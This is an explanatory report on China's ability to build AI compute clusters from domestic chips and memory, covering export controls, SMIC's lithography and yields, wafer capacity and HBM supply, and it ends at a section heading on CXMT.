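# Can Chinese firms build competitive AI compute from domestic parts? Production capacity and system design as limits

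## What an AI cluster is made of, and why Chinese firms are building their own

An AI cluster is a large group of processors that work together to train an AI model or run it for users. Its basic unit is the AI accelerator, or AI chip, which combines a processor specialized for multiplying and adding numbers quickly with the memory that supplies its data, all in one package. The American company Nvidia designs the accelerators that most AI developers prefer. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea make most of the memory. The United States has barred the best accelerators from China since 2022 and the best memory since 2024. Chinese firms, led by the electronics company Huawei, are now building their own clusters, using domestic parts as far as they can.

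How good those clusters can become depends on whether Chinese factories can make enough working chips and memory, and whether engineers can join the chips, each weaker than Nvidia's, into a machine that uses them efficiently. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reported that limited production keeps Huawei from meeting demand, and quoted Morgan Stanley analyst Charlie Chan as saying that "system-level competitiveness matters more than ever".

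### From wafer to cluster

A chip starts as part of a wafer, a disc of silicon 30 centimetres across. Lithography machines use light to project the circuit pattern onto the wafer, one layer at a time. A factory that makes chips to other companies' designs is called a foundry. Each generation of the manufacturing process, or process node, has a name such as 7 nm or 3 nm (nanometres). The names no longer correspond to any particular measurement, but a smaller number still means more transistors, the switches that do the calculating, in the same area. The densest nodes need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which China cannot import. Its foundries use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines instead, and can buy only some models of those.

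A saw then cuts the wafer into dies. A wafer has room for about 140 dies of 400 square millimetres, roughly the size of the two compute dies in Huawei's current chip, the Ascend 950, according to the research group Epoch AI. Not all 140 will work, and the share that do is called the yield. The industry usually states a factory's capacity in wafer starts per month, which doesn't account for yield.

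A logic die, which does the calculations, has little room to store data, so it is packaged next to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies. Both sit on an interposer, a slab of silicon with thousands of fine copper wires that carry data between them. Lithography limits a single die to about 850 square millimetres, so the bigger chips contain several. Nvidia's Blackwell generation joins two very large logic dies to eight stacks of HBM, and Huawei's Ascend 910C and 950 also have two compute dies each. The number of Ascend dies is therefore about twice the number of Ascend chips. Published figures sometimes mix up the two, so the unit is worth checking.

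Memory matters as much as logic in an AI chip. A language model might have a trillion weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and use 40 billion of them to produce each token (a word or a piece of one). At one byte per weight, those 40 billion fill 40 gigabytes. The Ascend 950DT, the version of the 950 with faster memory, reads 4 terabytes a second, so it would need 10 milliseconds to read them. The calculation takes about 80 billion operations, which the chip could do in less than a tenth of a millisecond at its peak of one petaFLOP/s (a million billion operations a second, on 8-bit numbers). For a single user, the arithmetic units would therefore be idle 99 percent of the time. The model also wouldn't fit on one chip. A trillion weights fill 1,000 gigabytes and the 950DT holds at most 144, so storing them takes seven chips, with almost no memory to spare.

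A model writes its answer token by token in a stage called decode. Reading the model's weights from memory limits speed in this stage, so operators serve many users at once and share each reading among them. In the earlier stage, called prefill, the model reads the prompt. It processes thousands of tokens together, so calculation becomes the limit. Huawei makes a separate version of the Ascend 950 for each stage.

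Training also relies on calculation, but it demands more of the network. Each chip processes its share of the text and computes how the weights should change. The chips must then combine their results before any can take the next step. A frontier model, one near the best that exist, takes tens of thousands of chips to train. Epoch AI points out that at that scale, communication takes up more of the time and the arithmetic units wait for data.

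Engineers mount AI chips in racks, cabinets that also hold network switches, power supplies and cooling. The fastest network connects a group of chips, called a scale-up domain, so tightly that software can treat them almost as one machine. In Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, the domain is one rack of 72 chips, each of which can send 900 gigabytes a second to the others. A slower scale-out network connects the racks at 100 gigabytes a second per chip. Huawei's domains are much larger. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 chips across 16 racks in a single domain, and its newer designs join thousands. Engineers call a domain that large a supernode, and Huawei calls its own a SuperPoD. A cluster consists of many scale-up domains connected by one scale-out network.

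### The export controls, from Washington and from Beijing

The US controls first targeted one company, Huawei. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, which requires American suppliers to get a licence before selling to it. TSMC in Taiwan could still make chips that Huawei designed. In May 2020 the department began requiring a licence to make Huawei's chips at any foundry in the world that used American equipment, which in practice meant every advanced one. It tightened the rule that August, and TSMC stopped deliveries in September. Huawei then had to rely on SMIC, a Shanghai foundry with older machines.

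In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, extended its restrictions from Huawei to all of China. It restricted the tools for making advanced logic and memory, along with accelerators that exceeded limits on both calculating speed and chip-to-chip bandwidth, including Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had the same calculating speed but slower links. In October 2023 BIS replaced the bandwidth test with limits on calculating speed, in total and per area of silicon, which also covered the A800 and H800. Nvidia's next model for China, the H20, had modest calculating speed but high memory bandwidth, which made it well suited to decode. In December 2024 BIS restricted the sale of HBM itself. According to Epoch AI, Chinese firms had stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before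 the rule took effect.

Policy on Nvidia's sales to China has since changed several times. The Trump administration halted exports of the H20 in April 2025 and relented three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Later that year Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which computes as fast as the H100 and has more and faster memory. BIS began reviewing applications one by one in January 2026, and Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, but they had to pass through the United States on their way to China and incur a 25 percent tariff there, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

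Beijing then became the obstacle, because US regulators required Chinese buyers to use the H200s inside China, while Beijing had told its technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their operations abroad. No H200s cleared customs for months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that exports so far had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). The first deliveries under Chinese import licences reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. Most of each company's US allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, still had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

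By early November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports, according to two unnamed people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). That would be about two thirds of the compute Epoch AI expects from Huawei's entire 2026 production. But the number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. For 600,000 chips, that would be $4,000 each, when they cost tens of thousands of dollars. Either Nvidia booked most of the sales of these chips elsewhere or the 600,000 figure is too high. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping the chips to China at all. She gave no reason, according to AsiaOne.

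Two days later a new BIS rule took effect, aimed at Chinese companies that rent American chips in data centres abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, wherever the data centre is. The threshold is 12 million units on BIS's measure of computing speed. An H100 scores just under 16,000, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, far fewer than a frontier training cluster uses. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers, and it leaves foundries fewer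 ways to show that a chip from an unapproved designer is not a restricted AI chip. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reported that China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion".

As of early December 2026, a Chinese company cannot legally buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, has no new H200s on the way from Nvidia, and can rent a large cluster abroad only if the supplier obtains a licence. Washington is responsible for most of this, but for most of the year Beijing restricted the H200 more tightly than Washington did. It kept its own companies short of compute to reduce their dependence on American technology.

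### Who makes what

Huawei does an unusual amount of the work itself. It designs the Ascend chips, the networks and racks around them, and CANN, the software programmers use in place of Nvidia's CUDA. It has also begun to design its own memory. SMIC manufactures the dies for the Ascend 950 on a 7 nm-class process without EUV lithography. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, produces ordinary memory in volume and is only now expanding into high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

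Other Chinese companies also design accelerators. Cambricon, in Beijing, specialises in them, and T-Head, Alibaba's chip-design arm, develops them largely for Alibaba's own cloud. Their chips add to the national total, but the companies compete with Huawei for scarce HBM. Nobody outside the companies knows how CXMT's HBM is really split, but Epoch AI assumes in its model that Huawei gets 75 percent of it in 2026 and 65 percent in 2028.

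Chinese AI chipmakers have plenty of demand. Nvidia had 66 percent of the Chinese market in 2024, the brokerage Bernstein estimated, and its retreat has sent those customers to domestic suppliers. Huawei expected about $12 billion of revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion the year before, on orders from Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and others, Tom's Hardware reported. In a further sign of demand, Huawei then raised the price of its 950DT chip by 60 percent and told customers that components were short, according to The Straits Times.

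### Number, speed and utilization

One identity keeps the possible causes of a shortage apart:

**useful compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilization**

Peak speed is the rate at which a chip would calculate if it never had to wait for data. Utilization is the share of that rate that a real workload achieves. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 1 petaFLOP/s, delivers 3,000 petaFLOP/s at 30 percent utilization. If better software and a faster network raise utilization to 40 percent, the cluster gains as much speed as it would from adding about 3,333 chips at 30 percent utilization.

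Production capacity, meaning how many working dies, memory stacks and packaged chips the factories can make in a year, determines the number of chips. Process node and chip design determine each chip's peak speed. System design covers everything above the single chip, from the network and racks to power, cooling and software, and mostly affects utilization. Because utilization cannot exceed 100 percent, a system that already runs at 40 percent can improve at most two and a half times, while a country can in principle keep adding chips.

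Analysts often leave out utilization and combine the number of chips and their peak speed into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same total peak speed. On Epoch AI's estimates for 2026, Nvidia makes about four times as many chips as Huawei and each is nearly seven times as fast, so its total output in H100-equivalents is roughly 25 times Huawei's. Differences in software probably make the real gap wider.

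The three factors also affect one another. Huawei went from two dies of about 665 square millimetres in the 910C to two of about 400 in the 950, probably because smaller dies have a better yield, according to Epoch AI. That trades speed per chip for a larger number of chips. Weaker chips need a bigger network to reach the same total, and a bigger network has more places where data can get stuck. The identity counts only calculation, but during decode a chip with very low utilization may be doing all that its memory allows. Comparing memory bandwidth is fairer in that case, and more favourable to Huawei, because the 950DT has about half the calculating speed of an H100 but comparable bandwidth.

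### What "competitive" can mean

People who disagree about whether Chinese hardware has caught up, or ever will, are often comparing different things. Chip for chip, Huawei is well behind Nvidia. Its best chip has half the speed of one that Nvidia began shipping in 2022, and Nvidia's B300, a current model, is almost seven times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950 on 4-bit numbers, which both chips can handle. Huawei claims that networking and adaptation can make up for its chips' lower speed.

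An AI developer cares more about whether one cluster of Chinese parts can train a frontier model in a reasonable time. Weak chips do not rule that out, because a developer can use more of them. The Straits Times reported that the Chinese lab DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. That is about 80,000 H100-equivalents, which on paper is enough for serious training. But DeepSeek intends to run its models there, and as of September 2026 it and other leading Chinese labs still trained largely on Nvidia chips. Whether such a cluster could train a frontier model depends heavily on utilization, which in turn depends on the network and the software.

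Governments tend to have a third comparison in mind, which is whether China can produce as much total compute as American firms bring to market (most of it from TSMC's factories in Taiwan). Total output limits how many models a country can train and how many people can use them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output in 2026 will be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. A country in that position could still build one excellent cluster by concentrating its chips, but the cluster would use a large part of its supply. DeepSeek's 160,000 chips equal half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

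## Making processor dies without the most advanced lithography

SMIC makes most of China's advanced logic dies. Its DUV machines can't print the finest circuits in a single exposure, so it builds up those layers in several steps, a technique called multipatterning. This works well enough for Huawei to sell phones and AI chips that depend on it. But it takes more machine time, raises costs and ruins more dies, so Huawei gets fewer working Ascend chips from each wafer.

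### Multipatterning

Chipmakers describe how fine a pattern is by its pitch, the distance from one line to the next. The smallest pitch that a lithography machine can print in one exposure is

**pitch = 2 × k × wavelength / NA**

NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The factor k depends on the rest of the process and cannot go below 0.25. The best DUV machines use 193 nm light and have an NA of 1.35, so the smallest pitch they can print is 71 nm in theory and close to 80 nm in practice. EUV machines use 13.5 nm light, so their theoretical limit is about 20 nm even with a smaller NA of 0.33. The finest wires in a 7 nm-class chip have a pitch of 40 nm or less, which a single DUV exposure cannot print.

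The usual way around this is self-aligned double patterning:

1. The lithography machine prints temporary lines with a pitch of 80 nm.
2. Another tool coats the wafer with a thin film, which covers the top and both sides of every line.
3. An etching tool removes the film from the horizontal surfaces and leaves it on the sides.
4. A second etch removes the original lines. Two thin walls now stand where each line was, so the pitch is 40 nm.
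5. The walls act as a stencil for etching the pattern into the layer below.

If the factory coats the walls and repeats steps 2 to 4, the pitch halves again, which is called quadruple patterning. Either way, the result is long parallel lines, but a circuit needs short, separate pieces, so the factory has to cut the lines with further exposures. Finer lines tend to need more of these exposures.

In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor for the research firm SemiAnalysis to see where SMIC uses each method. SMIC makes the chip on N+3, the same process it uses for the Ascend 950. The transistors' silicon fins have a pitch of about 32 nm, which is consistent with quadruple patterning from lines printed at 128 nm. The lowest wiring layer, at 32.5 nm, also appears to use quadruple patterning. The next two, at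 38 and 40 nm, are at the limit of double patterning. From the fifth wiring layer up, the pitch is 80 nm or more, so one exposure is enough.

Every extra exposure sends the wafer through the lithography machine again, and each time the factory also has to coat, develop, etch, clean and measure it. A factory with a fixed number of machines therefore finishes fewer wafers. This matters more in China because Chinese foundries can't freely buy more machines.

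Yield also falls. A cut has to land on the right line, and when lines are 32.5 nm apart, an error of several nanometres can break a neighbouring wire or leave two wires joined. Uneven films also shift the lines. If a factory adds 50 steps and each ruins only one die in 200, together they ruin 22 percent of the dies. Rajesh Krishnamurthy of TechInsights, another firm that takes chips apart, expected "significant yield challenges" for N+3 because of its tight wiring, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date*.

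The process is also slow. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend takes about eight months from wafer start to packaged chip, compared with about three months for similar nodes at TSMC, Tom's Hardware reported. A long cycle delays the benefit of new capacity, though it does not by itself reduce monthly output. If the estimate is right, the chips that Huawei finishes in 2026 started as wafers between about May 2025 and April 2026. The long cycle also slows learning, because engineers who change a process step may wait most of a year to see the effect on finished chips.

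### SMIC's nodes: N+2, N+3 and what may follow

SMIC has published no roadmap for its advanced nodes (TechInsights, *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis*), so outsiders learn about them mainly from teardowns. Its first 7 nm-class process, N+1, appeared in 2022. N+2 followed in 2023, in the phone chip with which Huawei resumed making its own processors. N+3 is SMIC's newest process in mass production.

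Ahmad and Wagner put N+3's density at 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre. TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm process that uses some EUV, has 107.7 million. SMIC has therefore matched the density of an older TSMC node without EUV, though its wiring needed quadruple patterning where TSMC's needed only double. N+3 is less dense than TSMC's 5 nm process, which has about 138 million, so the press reports that describe it as a 5 nm process are generous. TSMC's N3P, which Nvidia uses for its new Rubin chips, has about 224 million, roughly twice as many as N+3.

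The two teardown firms disagree about how SMIC achieved the gain. TechInsights saw little improvement in the transistors and credited most of the gain to finer wiring, according to Wccftech's *Huawei’s Kirin 9030 Chip Is Testing The Limits Of DUV-Based Multi-Patterning Lithography*. Ahmad and Wagner measured a 9.5 percent reduction in transistor gate spacing as well as finer wiring. If TechInsights is right, SMIC has relied even more heavily on the layers that are hardest to make with DUV.

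Designers build logic from small standard blocks called cells, and density rises as cells shrink. In SMIC's N+3 process, a cell is 228 nm high and the gates are 57 nm apart. Ahmad and Wagner think a future N+4 could reduce these to 198 and 54 nm. The area per transistor would fall by 18 percent, and density would rise to 137.8 million transistors per square millimetre, about the level of TSMC's 5 nm process. SMIC would need quadruple patterning on at least one more wiring layer, and probably two. Ahmad and Wagner expect the step to N+4 to take longer and cost more than the step from N+2 to N+3, with less room for error.

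For N+5, SMIC would have to move the power wiring to the back of the wafer, which frees space on the front but requires thinning the wafer and aligning patterns on both sides. The estimated density is 163.6 million transistors per square millimetre, still 27 percent below that of N3P, which TSMC makes now. Epoch AI expects the Ascend 970 to be the first Ascend chip made on N+4, in late 2028, and TSMC's density to remain roughly twice SMIC's through 2030.

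SMIC's customers are further behind on power consumption than on density. Apple's low-power phone core does 20 percent more integer work than the Kirin 9030's fastest core and draws 1 watt, compared with 4.5 for the Kirin core. Part of the difference comes from Apple's better core design rather than SMIC's process. A data centre full of SMIC's chips would also need more power for the same work, on a much larger scale.

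### Why Huawei shrank its dies

A single defect in the wrong place can ruin a die, so a large die is less likely to work than a small one. The simplest model assumes that defects fall on the wafer at random:

**Y = exp(−A × D)**

Y is the yield, A is the area of the die and D is the number of fatal defects per unit of area. Doubling the area squares the yield, so a process that makes 70 percent of its small dies correctly would make only 49 percent correctly if they had twice the area.

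Foundries rarely publish D, but it can be calculated from one known or assumed yield. Epoch AI uses an illustrative yield of 70 percent for the Kirin 9020, a phone processor of 137 square millimetres. This gives D = −ln(0.70) / 1.37 cm², or about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At that density, the 665-square-millimetre dies in the Ascend 910C would have a yield of exp(−6.65 × 0.26), or about 18 percent. The Ascend 950's dies, at about 400 square millimetres, would have a yield of about 35 percent.

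Large dies also waste more area at the wafer's round edge. The table combines both effects for a foundry that starts 20,000 wafers a month (240,000 a year) and uses them all for one product.

| Die | Dies per wafer | Yield | Working dies per wafer | Working dies per year | Chips per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone processor, 137 mm² | 460 | 70% | 320 | 77 million | 77 million |
| Ascend 950 die, 400 mm² | 140 | 35% | 49 | 11.9 million | 5.9 million |
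| Ascend 910C die, 665 mm² | 80 | 18% | 14 | 3.4 million | 1.7 million |

The chip numbers are based on two dies per Ascend and exclude packaging losses. With the smaller dies, Huawei gets 3.5 times as many chips from the same number of wafers. Each chip has 40 percent less logic silicon, but total working silicon more than doubles. Huawei could afford a larger die while many of the 910C's dies came from TSMC, whose yields are better. Once it depended on SMIC, a 665-square-millimetre die was very expensive to make.

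These yields are rough estimates. Real defects tend to cluster, so more large dies are free of defects than the simple formula predicts. A common correction for clustering, fitted to the same 70 percent, gives 39 percent for the 950's die and 24 percent for the 910C's. AI processors also have many identical cores, so a designer can switch off a faulty one and still sell the processor. However, the 950's yield could be lower than estimated because it uses N+3, a newer and harder process than the N+2 used for the Kirin 9020. Around the end of 2025, the market research firm TrendForce still described N+2 as the Chinese process with the best stability and yield.

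Reports of actual yields are scarce, and few of them give the die size needed to interpret them. Bloomberg reported a yield of roughly 20 percent for Cambricon's largest dies on N+2, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. At 0.26 defects per square centimetre, the formula gives 20 percent for a die of about 620 square millimetres. If Cambricon's dies are around that size, Epoch AI's illustration is close to what SMIC was achieving. In September 2025, people familiar with Huawei's plans called yields "underwhelming" but said output had improved over the summer, according to Gulf News' reprint of a Bloomberg report, *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*.

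Reducing defects would help large dies the most. If SMIC halved its defect density, it would produce 68 percent more working 400 mm² dies and more than twice as many working 665 mm² dies. The best size for an Ascend die therefore depends on how quickly SMIC reduces defects, and Huawei has to choose the size years before the chip ships.

### How many wafers China can process

Estimates of China's advanced capacity differ by more than a factor of two. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, another SemiAnalysis report, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) put SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafer starts a month by the end of 2025. They expected 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called these numbers conservative. Five months later, sources in a Nikkei Asia report carried by KrASIA, *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*, put the whole country's capacity at less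 than 20,000 wafers, with a target of 100,000 in one to two years.

Some of the gap may come from definitions, since a factory can have machines installed for more wafers than it produces. The bank UBS estimated 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month in 2025 for a group of "advanced" factories. Shilov, in *China to increase leading edge chip output by 5x in two years*, takes that group to include nodes as old as 28 nm, in which case the 7 nm figure must be considerably lower. A lower figure would fit Nikkei's number better than SemiAnalysis's.

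SMIC does not report advanced capacity separately, so its financial results do not settle whether it is making many more Ascend dies. In the third quarter of 2026 its revenue reached a record $3.19 billion, up 34 percent from a year earlier, and its factories ran at 97.3 percent of capacity, according to 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026). *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) reports that co-chief executive Zhao Haijun credited AI-related demand, but the examples were power chips, specialty memory and controllers.

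SMIC's total capacity does help to test the targets. SMIC states it in equivalents of 8-inch wafers, and the 12-inch (30-centimetre) wafers used for advanced chips have 2.25 times the area. The total was 1.059 million a month at the end of 2025, according to TrendForce, and 1.117 million in the third quarter of 2026. That nine-month increase equals about 26,000 of the larger wafers a month, for chips of every kind. SemiAnalysis's forecast of an extra 15,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 is plausible, since it would take up a bit under half of a year's expansion at that rate. Going from 20,000 to 100,000 advanced wafers a month would take SMIC more than two years, even if it devoted all its new capacity to advanced chips. To meet the national target on time, it would have to convert older lines or leave much of the work to other companies.

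According to Ahmad and Wagner, SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, because the government told it to. Hua Hong has begun 7 nm production and aims for several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to a Reuters report cited in heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*.

Factories linked to Huawei could add more, but their status is unclear. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that three plants dedicated to Huawei would open by the end of 2026 and could together produce more than SMIC's existing lines of the same kind. Huawei told the newspaper it had no plans for its own plants, according to The Standard's *News of SMIC's bid to double 7 nm chip production*. But Patel and colleagues believe Huawei owns and operates the three plants. Nikkei reported in February 2026 that the Huawei-linked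 chipmakers were still running pilot lines or preparing for production, so they probably contributed little to that year's output.

### Who gets the wafers

Huawei's phones compete with its AI chips for the same wafers. At the yields in the table, ten million phone processors take about 31,000 wafers a year, which could instead supply the dies for about 770,000 Ascend 950s. That is half the Ascends Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Patel and colleagues thought SMIC favoured phone chips in 2025 because small dies made better business sense at its yields. They also argued that China had no strategic reason to keep favouring them, since Xiaomi and Oppo can still get their phone chips from TSMC. Huawei can't, so switching wafers from phone chips to AI chips would hurt its own phone business.

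SMIC's results show phone chips falling from 21.5 to 14.3 percent of wafer revenue in a year. This is weak evidence that some advanced capacity has moved to AI, because the category covers all the chips in a phone, including many that SMIC makes on old processes.

Cambricon also wants wafers for the roughly 500,000 accelerators it planned to deliver in 2026, more than three times its 2025 output. By July 2026, 15 chip designers were competing for SMIC's 7 nm capacity, according to *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026). Nikkei's sources said that central and local governments help decide how much each designer gets, with Huawei first in line, followed by Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head. A smaller designer could have a good chip, plenty of orders and a supply of memory, and still be unable to get enough dies.

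### Do logic dies still limit output?

Patel and colleagues forecast that by the end of 2025 HBM would replace SMIC as the bottleneck for Ascend production. They thought the memory shortage would limit Huawei to about 300,000 910Cs in 2026, when it could otherwise make more than 5 million. They also pointed out that Beijing had asked Washington to relax its controls on HBM but had not asked for lithography machines or more access to TSMC.

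They write that 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for "millions of Ascend die per month". But 20,000 wafers have room for only 1.6 million dies of the 910C's size, even if every die works. At 18 percent yield, those wafers would produce about 280,000 dies a month, or 3.4 million a year, so they probably meant "per year". The figure of 5 million chips is an upper bound, because at the same yield, that many 910Cs would take nearly all of the 60,000 wafers a month that they expected SMIC to have in 2026, leaving almost nothing for phones or Cambricon.

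Bloomberg's report from the same month was less optimistic. It said Huawei planned up to 1.6 million Ascend dies for 2026, after up to 1 million in 2025, with both numbers including dies already in stock. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC alone to make about 2.5 million dies in 2025, enough for 1 million 910Cs, which use two dies each, and almost half a million single-die 910Bs. Huawei's lower numbers could partly reflect the memory shortage, since there is little point in processing dies that will have no memory. But Bloomberg's sources also blamed poor yields and the difficulty of packaging two dies together. Five months later, a person familiar with SMIC's work told Nikkei that "the key bottleneck is still the quality and quantity of the output".

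Much of the disagreement over the bottleneck is about how many wafers SMIC processes. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.07 million Ascend 950s and 430,000 910Cs in 2026. At the yields in the table, and if one chip in five fails in packaging, the dies would take roughly 11,000 wafers a month, or somewhat fewer if TSMC dies remain in stock. If SMIC can process 60,000 a month, Huawei has far more logic capacity than it can use, and SemiAnalysis is right. If China's capacity is below 20,000, the remaining wafers would make about 35 million phone processors a year, with none left for Cambricon chips. Huawei sells tens of millions of phones, so logic would then be about as scarce as memory.

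The Ascend 950PR, Huawei's chip for prefill, is the best evidence that HBM supply is not the only limit on production. Epoch AI thinks the chip uses ordinary memory instead, so an HBM shortage should not hold it back. Yet Tom's Hardware reported that Huawei's target of 750,000 chips for 2026 would fall short of demand and that the price had risen by about 20 percent. The dies for 750,000 chips should take only about 3,000 wafers a month. Either N+3 yields far fewer working dies than the table assumes, or SMIC is giving Huawei few N+3 wafers, or the limit is packaging or the supply of ordinary memory. Timing also matters because, with an eight-month cycle, most of the 2026 chips started on a process that had only just entered mass production.

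For Ascends that need HBM, memory was probably a tighter limit than logic in 2026, but logic could become the tighter one as memory production grows. Huawei plans to double performance per chip with the 960 in 2027 and again with the 970 in 2028, while moving to N+4 raises transistor density by only about a fifth. Most of the gain therefore has to come from putting more silicon in each package, so each chip will use a larger share of a wafer.

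## High-bandwidth memory, the part in shortest supply

About half of the Ascend chips that Huawei makes in 2026 need HBM, and Chinese factories can supply less than half of it. Epoch AI estimates that 750,000 chips use HBM and that about 240,000 of those have Chinese stacks. The other 510,000 use foreign stacks that Chinese firms bought before the December 2024 rule or smuggled in afterwards.

### From memory die to stack

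The dies in an HBM stack are DRAM, the same technology as a computer's ordinary working memory, which stores each bit as an electric charge. Making a stack takes six main steps:

1. A memory factory makes DRAM dies on a wafer. They are larger than ordinary ones, partly because they need room for vertical connections.
2. An etching tool cuts narrow holes deep into each die, and other tools fill the holes with copper. Engineers call these connections through-silicon vias. CXMT's newest dies have about 3,000 each, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026).
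3. The factory tests the dies and marks the faulty ones.
4. A grinding machine thins the wafer to a few hundredths of a millimetre, and a saw cuts the dies apart.
5. A bonding machine stacks eight or twelve working dies on a base die, which connects them to the processor. Tiny solder bumps join each die to the one below.
6. The factory tests the finished stack and sends it to a packaging company, which mounts it beside the logic dies.

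HBM is fast because it has a wide connection to the processor. A stack of HBM3E has 1,024 data lines, each of which can carry up to 9.6 billion bits a second under the industry standard, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*. The stack's total is 1.2 terabytes a second. A typical DDR5 module, the kind in a desktop computer, has 64 data lines and delivers about 50 gigabytes a second. HBM3E is newer than HBM2E and HBM3, and older than HBM4.

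Decode needs this bandwidth even when many users share each read of the model's weights, because the chip must also read each user's KV cache, a record of the conversation so far, for every new token. On a busy chip, weights and caches fill the memory, and the chip may have to read nearly all of it to give each user one more token. The Ascend 950DT needs 36 milliseconds to read its 144 gigabytes, so each user gets at most about 28 tokens a second. The 950PR has slower memory and needs 80 milliseconds to read 128 gigabytes, which limits each user to 12 or 13 tokens a second.

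### How losses multiply

A factory loses memory dies at two stages:

**overall yield = share of dies that pass the test × share of stacks that work**

In the SemiAnalysis report *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) estimate these shares at roughly 35 and 70 percent for CXMT's eight-layer HBM3. Multiplying them gives an overall yield of about 25 percent.

One bad die ruins a stack, so the factory has to test the dies before stacking them. If CXMT stacked untested dies with a yield of 35 percent, only about one stack in 4,400 would have eight good dies. Stacking also causes losses, because thin dies can crack or warp and some bonds fail. A 70 percent stacking yield over eight layers means losing a little over 4 percent per layer. At the same loss per layer, 59 percent of twelve-layer stacks would work, and the overall yield would drop to about 20 percent.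 Wang and colleagues also expect lower yields for twelve-layer stacks.

Packaging wastes still more memory. An Ascend 910C carries eight stacks, and if the package fails, Huawei loses all eight along with two logic dies. Epoch AI assumes that one package in five fails. At these rates, 35 of every 100 memory dies pass their test, about 25 end up in working stacks, and about 20 end up in working accelerators.

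In Wang and colleagues' model, the low yield of individual dies limits CXMT's output more than stacking losses do, although they call stacking the major obstacle. Perfect stacking would raise output by 43 percent, while raising the die yield from 35 to 70 percent would double it. The dies are hard to make because they are large and have to meet stricter requirements than ordinary DRAM. CXMT probably hasn't reached the industry's usual yield of 85 to 90 percent even for ordinary DRAM on the same process.

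### The foreign stockpile

BIS announced its HBM controls on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Buyers had expected the rule for months. Patel and colleagues found that Samsung alone sold 11.4 million stacks directly to China, 7 million of them in that last month. Samsung had won little business from Western AI chip designers, so it had memory to spare. Other suppliers and routes brought the total to about 13 million stacks.

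Most of these stacks hold 16 gigabytes. A 910C has 128 gigabytes of memory, so it takes eight, and 13 million stacks are enough for about 1.6 million chips. That assumes no packaging losses and no other use for the memory. Epoch AI's more detailed account gives a much smaller remainder for 2026:

| | Million stacks |
|---|---|
| Whole stockpile | 13.0 |
| Huawei's share, assumed to be 80% | 10.4 |
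| Used for 300,000 Ascend 910Bs, at four stacks each | 1.5 |
| Used for 610,000 Ascend 910Cs, at eight stacks each | 6.1 |
| Left at the start of 2026 | 2.8 |

The amounts used include the stacks lost in failed packages. Allowing for the same losses, the remaining 2.8 million stacks are enough for 280,000 910Cs. Epoch AI then adds 150,000 chips, for a total of 430,000, because it thinks smuggled memory replaced part of the stockpile in 2025.

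This remainder of 280,000 chips depends heavily on the guess that Huawei got 80 percent of the stockpile. The remainder would be 150,000 if Huawei got 70 percent, and 410,000 if it got 90 percent.

Patel and colleagues expected the stockpile to run out by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI now expects that to happen in 2026. Huawei can't use the old stacks in its new chip, the 950DT, because most are HBM2E, which is too slow, and each of the chip's four memory sites needs a stack of at least 24 gigabytes.

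### CXMT's ramp

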